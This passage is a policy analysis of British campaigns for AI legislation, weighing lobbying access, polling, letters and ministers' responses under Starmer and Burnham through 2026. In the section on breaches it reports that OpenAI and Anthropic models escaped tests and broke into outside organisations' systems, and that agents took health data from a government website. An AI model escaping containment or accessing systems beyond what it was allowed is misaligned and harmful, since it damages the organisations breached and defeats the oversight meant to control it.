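Most of ControlAI's supporters cannot introduce a government bill. Ministers have to defend the government's position in public, so they could hardly sign a statement criticising it for delay. A signatory who joined the government would have to stop openly pressing for a change of policy.

AI companies have much better access to ministers than campaigners do. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters in the fifteen months to the end of 2025. The technology department held 314 of these, about five a week. It held none with ControlAI, which had about one meeting with a minister from any department. Google and DeepMind met the technology department's ministers 37 times, compared with 28 meetings for all non-industry representatives combined. Twelve AI organisations also paid outside lobbying firms, in some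 cases three each.

As lgonza acknowledges, the two sides differ because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. The comparison also sets one small group against more than 50 organisations, which had at most ten or eleven meetings each on average, though that is still far more than one. Many meetings may have been about investment or the use of AI in public services rather than frontier regulation, and ministers are supposed to talk to businesses. MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so nobody knows how often the companies also briefed backbenchers.

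The imbalance still matters because a minister who hears from Google most weeks will know in detail what a new law could cost the company, but may hear the case for that law only when a backbencher asks a question, with a few minutes to answer. Signatures can narrow this gap a little by giving campaigners a reason to ask for a meeting. ControlAI did brief the Prime Minister's office, but one briefing is much less contact than a company gets by talking to ministers weekly.

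Backbenchers are more useful to a campaign when the government is weak or needs their votes for something else. A Labour government with a large majority can ignore complaints from 25 of its own MPs, but might be more willing to compromise with them before a close vote. Some of a signature's value therefore lies in future parliaments, and is lost if the signatory retires or loses an election.

### What the public wants

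Politicians who want an AI law often say that the public supports one. In July 2026, a peer who was an adviser to the law firm DLA Piper, almost certainly Clement-Jones, told the Lords that "nine in 10 of the British public clearly want" mandatory standards for AI (Parallel Parliament). He did not cite a poll, a sample or the question asked.

He may have been thinking of ControlAI's YouGov survey, but the 87% in that poll wanted proof of safety before release, not a ban on superintelligence. Proof of safety is a stricter demand than mandatory standards, which could mean little more than publishing a test report. Most people will agree that a product should be safe, especially if someone else pays for the tests. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would accept later access to new AI tools, or fewer technology jobs in Britain, in exchange for stricter rules.

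Even an accurate figure of 87% would not show how many of an MP's constituents care enough to change their vote. The number who write to their MP is a rough guide. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026. Greenpeace's voter campaign, with at least 300 staff and 2,500 trained volunteers, produced about the same number of emails to election candidates, so ControlAI did well for a group of its size. But the Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change. Spread evenly, that is about 300 constituents per MP, compared with about 15 emails per MP about superintelligence.

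## Whether the campaigns changed government policy

AI went from a minor item on Andy Burnham's agenda in July 2026 to the top item by November. The campaigns may have helped in September, when he put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency less than two weeks after parliamentarians asked him to use the presidency to seek an international agreement. AISI, the heads of AI companies and a cyberattack on a government department had more influence on his starker warnings in November. None of this led to a date for an AI bill.

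### Two years of campaigning, events and ministers' positions

| Date | Campaigns | Other events | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ControlAI's signature campaign begins | | Peter Kyle says the promised bill will not toughen the companies' testing terms |
| February to June 2025 | ControlAI briefs its first 70 parliamentarians | The US Vice President attacks European regulation | Ministers widen and postpone the bill |
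| August to September 2025 | PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind; CLTR's emergency plan | | Ministers still promise a comprehensive bill |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | ControlAI passes 100 signatories; peers debate superintelligence | | Liz Kendall says she is not planning an all-encompassing bill |
| March to May 2026 | Alex Sobel tables the shutdown amendment, NC12 | | The King's Speech contains no AI bill |
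| July to August 2026 | Peers revive the shutdown power | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into outside systems | Burnham takes office and abolishes the technology department |
| 1 to 15 September 2026 | Sobel introduces his bill (8th); more than 70 parliamentarians sign the September letter (11th) | The US opposes new G20 bodies on AI; OpenAI calls for mandatory rules | Ministers decline to back Sobel's bill |
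| 21 to 22 September 2026 | | World leaders meet at the UN | Burnham promises to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency |
| October 2026 | | | Ministers table an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents |
| November 2026 | Ben Lake's Commons debate; PauseAI UK's march | The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions; AISI's letter | Burnham announces four guardrails and a Cabinet committee |
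| Early December 2026 | | | There is still no date for a bill |

In the first eighteen months of its campaign, ControlAI gained supporters while ministers moved further away from the bill they had promised. This is fairly good evidence that gaining supporters was not enough by itself to persuade Keir Starmer's government to introduce the bill. The campaign might have stopped ministers from dropping the manifesto pledge, but nobody can test that without knowing what ministers would have done without it.

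So much happened in the five months from July 2026 that almost any event in the table comes shortly before some change in government policy. This makes it difficult to tell from timing alone whether the campaigns caused any of the changes.

### What Burnham changed

Burnham had little interest in AI when he took office. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in his first week, according to RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*. The Spectator Australia's *Burnham's AI shakeup is a shambles* (2026) criticised him for scrapping a department that was on its way to becoming a rare government success.

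By 30 November, Burnham was calling on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, *Burnham*, Politics.co.uk, 2026). Kyle, as technology secretary, had already warned at a security conference in early 2025, when ControlAI's campaign was only a few months old, that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Burnham went further by making human control the main aim of Britain's G20 year.

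The new Cabinet committee could matter more than the language, because Burnham will chair it and ministers will have to settle their disagreements about AI in front of him. The Prime Minister's Office describes the committee's job as unlocking AI's opportunities "while managing it safely", so the committee could easily spend most of its time on growth.

His government has changed the law on frontier AI very little. AISI still tests models only with the developer's consent, and ministers have rejected both the shutdown power and Sobel's ban. The nearest thing to a legislative change is the October amendment on AI-related cyber incidents. Burnham has also promised an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the cyber-security bill.

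### Ten days after the September letter

The best evidence that the campaigns influenced Burnham is the September letter. Its signers asked him on 11 September to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on superintelligence. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 21 September he told reporters Britain would try to broker a worldwide deal on AI during that presidency. The signers had named the forum as well as the subject, so a coincidence is less likely than if they had only asked him to act on AI. The government also commented on the letter within days, so officials knew about it.

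But AI was on the G20's agenda before the letter. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States would press members not to create new oversight bodies for AI, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami that December. British officials had to prepare a response regardless of the letter, and a new Prime Minister, about to host the G20 in the city region where he had been mayor, needed a purpose for it.

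Burnham also had a diplomatic reason. Shortly before his first meeting with Donald Trump, he described AI as a subject on which they could agree (Otago Daily Times, *Burnham wants to show 'connection' with Trump*). He said both wanted a balance, without becoming "a doom-monger about AI". He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in his UN speech (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

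In the speech, Burnham linked his G20 announcement to a meeting that King Charles had convened the week before, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The meeting took place after the letter and before the promise, and it presumably concerned AI. If so, it is more likely than the letter to have prompted the promise, since Burnham mentioned it himself. He had also told reporters that warnings from people who know about AI had made him think again. He seems to have meant scientists and executives rather than MPs, although the campaigners had spent nearly two years passing on those people's warnings.

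Burnham's promise is also quite different from what the signers wanted. They asked for a ban on superintelligence in the UK and "a coalition of the willing" abroad. He offered agreed principles and standards, which small groups of countries would work out as the G20 did after the 2008 financial crisis.

That week, Finland and Norway put forward a declaration on keeping frontier AI under human control, along with a proposal for global oversight, and 22 countries adopted it without Britain or the United States. This account comes from a weak source, an article from London on the Armenian site Mitk. It quotes an unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking, who said that Burnham's team wanted cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements would alienate the White House. If this is right, Burnham accepted the letter's choice of forum but turned down the first coalition available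 to him.

The advice that officials gave Burnham before the speech could largely settle whether the letter led him to make AI the theme of the presidency. The campaigners would have a strong claim if the theme first appeared after 11 September, with the letter attached, but an August planning paper that already included the theme would rule the letter out as its source. The government has not published these papers, and it can often refuse freedom-of-information requests for advice on policies it is still developing. The official lists of ministers' meetings for July to September 2026 would be easier to get, and would show whether ControlAI met Burnham or his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, but not what they discussed.

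### The breaches and the companies' calls for rules

Breaches by AI models that came to light in the summer may explain both the backbenchers' letter and Burnham's promise. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had reached the systems of three organisations. Mondaq notes that Sobel's bill followed these incidents. If the breaches alarmed the backbenchers and Burnham separately, the letter would not have caused the promise, even though it came shortly before it.

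The UN declaration gives some support to this explanation, because governments evidently did not need ControlAI to notice the problem. Finland, Norway and Australia all backed a stronger text than Britain would sign, although British parliamentarians had not lobbied their governments. According to the Mitk article, Australia's prime minister told the assembly that OpenAI's agents had taken health data from a government website.

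By 4 September, a week before the letter, British ministers had already begun exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. Peers had tabled their shutdown clause by then, so it might have prompted ministers as well. The officials' advice could again show whether it did, especially if the advice discussed the clause or borrowed its wording.

The breaches explain Burnham's timing less well. OpenAI disclosed its breach in the same month that he abolished the technology department, and he did not make his G20 promise until two months later. Something else probably had to persuade him that the breaches were more than embarrassing accidents at American companies.

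Some of that persuasion came from the AI companies. In September, OpenAI called on governments to impose mandatory safety requirements on frontier developers, with independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and ...*. The heads of Anthropic and xAI also backed a slower pace. Ministers had long worried that regulation would drive investment away, a worry that is harder to sustain when the companies are asking for rules. The article points out that OpenAI's request was not selfless, since it can afford expensive compliance better than its smaller rivals.

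Burnham's guardrails look more like the companies' proposals than the campaigners'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for independent evaluators in his November essay, according to IBTimes UK. Burnham's office reported that he had asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what governments should do. Notes of those conversations would show whether either man suggested any of the guardrails. The similarity is not enough to establish this, because AISI and the campaigners also favour outside checks.

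Amodei also proposed measures to manage the pace of development, which Burnham left out. Burnham gave no timetable for mandatory rules, although OpenAI had asked for them. If he had simply been following the companies, he would probably have promised a bill. A wish to keep the White House's support better explains what he left out.

### Three days in November

On Saturday 28 November, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it had taken services offline because of a cyberattack, according to Cyprus Mail. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis the same day. AISI's directors dated their letter to him 29 November, and he appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November.

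There is direct evidence that AISI influenced what the Prime Minister said. He read part of the letter aloud. The Associated Press reported that he also told the MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", a phrase The Straits Times attributes to the letter. His office attributed his view that a tipping point might be near to his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies.

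There is no comparable evidence that the campaigners influenced the government. NC12 did use a phrase from a peer's speech in early 2026, but that was influence within Parliament. The announcement from Burnham's office doesn't use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", or mention any campaign group. This omission is only weak evidence against the campaigners' influence, since any Prime Minister would rather credit his own experts than a pressure group. The announcement does overlap somewhat with the campaigners' proposals, because ControlAI's draft bill would ban automated AI research, the activity that prompted AISI's warning.

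Several commentators quoted by The Week thought events had forced Burnham to act. The Financial Times said AI was "largely peripheral" for him in July and that his learning curve since then had been "steep". Andrew McDonald of Politico wrote that Downing Street felt it had to show "a grip on the issue" as frightening stories about AI became more prominent. Tom Ough of UnHerd wrote that it took the attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". None of the quoted passages mentions the campaigns, including the one by Robert Booth of The Guardian, who first reported the September letter. But the extracts are short, and Booth may have written more about it elsewhere.

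The attack contributed more to the urgency of that week than to the policy. It came more than two months after Burnham promised to make AI central to the G20, and probably too late to affect the £500 million the Budget set aside for AI testing and cyber defence. It clearly prompted the investigation he ordered and the review of other departments' defences.

Other official warnings had already helped make the case for action. Earlier in November, the National Cyber Security Centre told Britain to be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England warned of risks from frontier models. To separate the attack's influence from that of AISI's advice, an outsider would need to see a draft of Burnham's committee statement from before 28 November. If the draft already included the four guardrails, the attack gave him little more than a vivid example.

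Burnham set out his guardrails in Parliament in answer to a question from Liam Byrne, a select committee chair. But his office had already told journalists what he would say about AI, so the policy did not come from Byrne's question.

### Arguments that were ready before the crisis

The campaigns may have had more effect on how Parliament could respond once the breaches happened. Peers had already held two debates on superintelligence, and Sobel had tabled NC12 four months before OpenAI's models broke into any systems. Peers could revive his clause within weeks, and ControlAI had a full bill for him by early September. Without that preparation, an alarmed backbencher would first have had to learn what superintelligence was and then find a lawyer to draft legislation.

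This influence also survived the change of Prime Minister. Most of the backbenchers and peers ControlAI briefed are still in Parliament, although many of the people who attended its No. 10 briefing, when Starmer was Prime Minister, have presumably left.

Some supporters also hold positions that let them press ministers. Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI bill on 14 September, and the government had to respond. His role does not prove that the campaign shaped the recommendation, which was not mainly about superintelligence. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for a regulator that could pause dangerous training, which is closer to what the campaigners want. To test the campaigners' influence, researchers could compare that committee's wording with the evidence it received from ControlAI and others, and ask its members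 what persuaded them.

The best evidence that the campaigns influenced the government would be a minister saying that a colleague's signature or a ControlAI briefing had changed their mind. Burnham came close to this when he told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. The campaigners would have a much stronger case if the person who persuaded him was a signatory.

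The campaigns would still have to share the credit. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, urged the new government to build on AISI, whose access to unreleased models it considered useful for both security and growth. Burnham's November offer of AISI's expertise to other countries is closer to this advice than to anything in the campaign statement.

The campaigns probably made a small difference to the G20 decision, and almost certainly a larger one to what Parliament had ready when Burnham began to take an interest. If the planning papers are ever published, they could show that the letter mattered more. AISI's advice explains the guardrails and the Cabinet committee better than the campaigns do, and the evidence of its influence is much stronger.

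### Did talk of extinction get in the way?

Some critics think the campaigners are asking for the impossible. Marr's LBC column, *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause, writes Andrew Marr*, calls demands to slow or halt AI "fatuous". He argues that nobody could disinvent the printing press or the atomic bomb, and that if Western companies stopped, the technology would leap ahead in China. The bomb is an awkward example, because governments have limited how many countries have it, and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI uses nuclear non-proliferation as his model. China is the more serious objection, and a ban in Britain alone would not address it. Marr opposes a halt but applauds Burnham's plan for guardrails.

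The Critic's *Liz Kendall* page, which lists the magazine's articles, carries the accusation that people warning of human extinction "have spent billions making sure we believe them". Whatever the worldwide figure, the British campaigns are not on that scale. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament.

A more substantial worry is that debating superintelligence leaves Parliament less time for the harm AI already does, such as faulty benefit decisions. Ministers' choices show little sign of this. When Kendall moved away from a single AI bill in December 2025, children's online safety was among her first priorities, while the frontier measures had no place in the timetable. A Labour supporter of a ban, writing for LabourList that month, blamed "competing priorities" for the missing bill. The same politician can also work on both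 issues. In the week after Sobel introduced his ban, his committee published a long report on privacy, accountability and people's right to know when AI makes decisions about them.

The critics have a better case on press coverage. More than 70 MPs and peers wanted to prohibit superintelligence, but TechRadar's article on that report said they wanted to "prohibit the development and operation of AI". The article's next sentence hints at the narrower aim. A reader who stopped before it might have dismissed the committee's proposals as part of a campaign to abolish AI.

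The demand for a ban could also make a modest bill harder to pass. It did not cause the early delays, because the bill had already slipped by June 2025, when ControlAI had only a few dozen signatures and ministers were worried about American politics and copyright. But since September 2026 it has given ministers an easier argument to answer. At Labour's conference, Narayan argued that Britain did not need a bill because it had in effect already banned superintelligence. Even if that were true, it would be no reason to leave safety tests voluntary. He could avoid the question of testing because the bill under discussion was about a ban.

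ControlAI responds that milder language would misrepresent what the experts have said. More than 100 parliamentarians signed its statement even though it included the word "extinction". Ministers were already exploring narrower powers when Sobel introduced his ban, so the ban can't have prompted that work. A campaigner could still argue that a radical demand makes a moderate one look reasonable.

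In January 2026, Lord Tarassenko rejected a moratorium but asked ministers to consult on compulsory access to models for AISI. His position is some evidence against the idea that the demand for a ban put people off regulation in general, since that should have led some of the ban's opponents in Parliament to oppose lighter rules as well.
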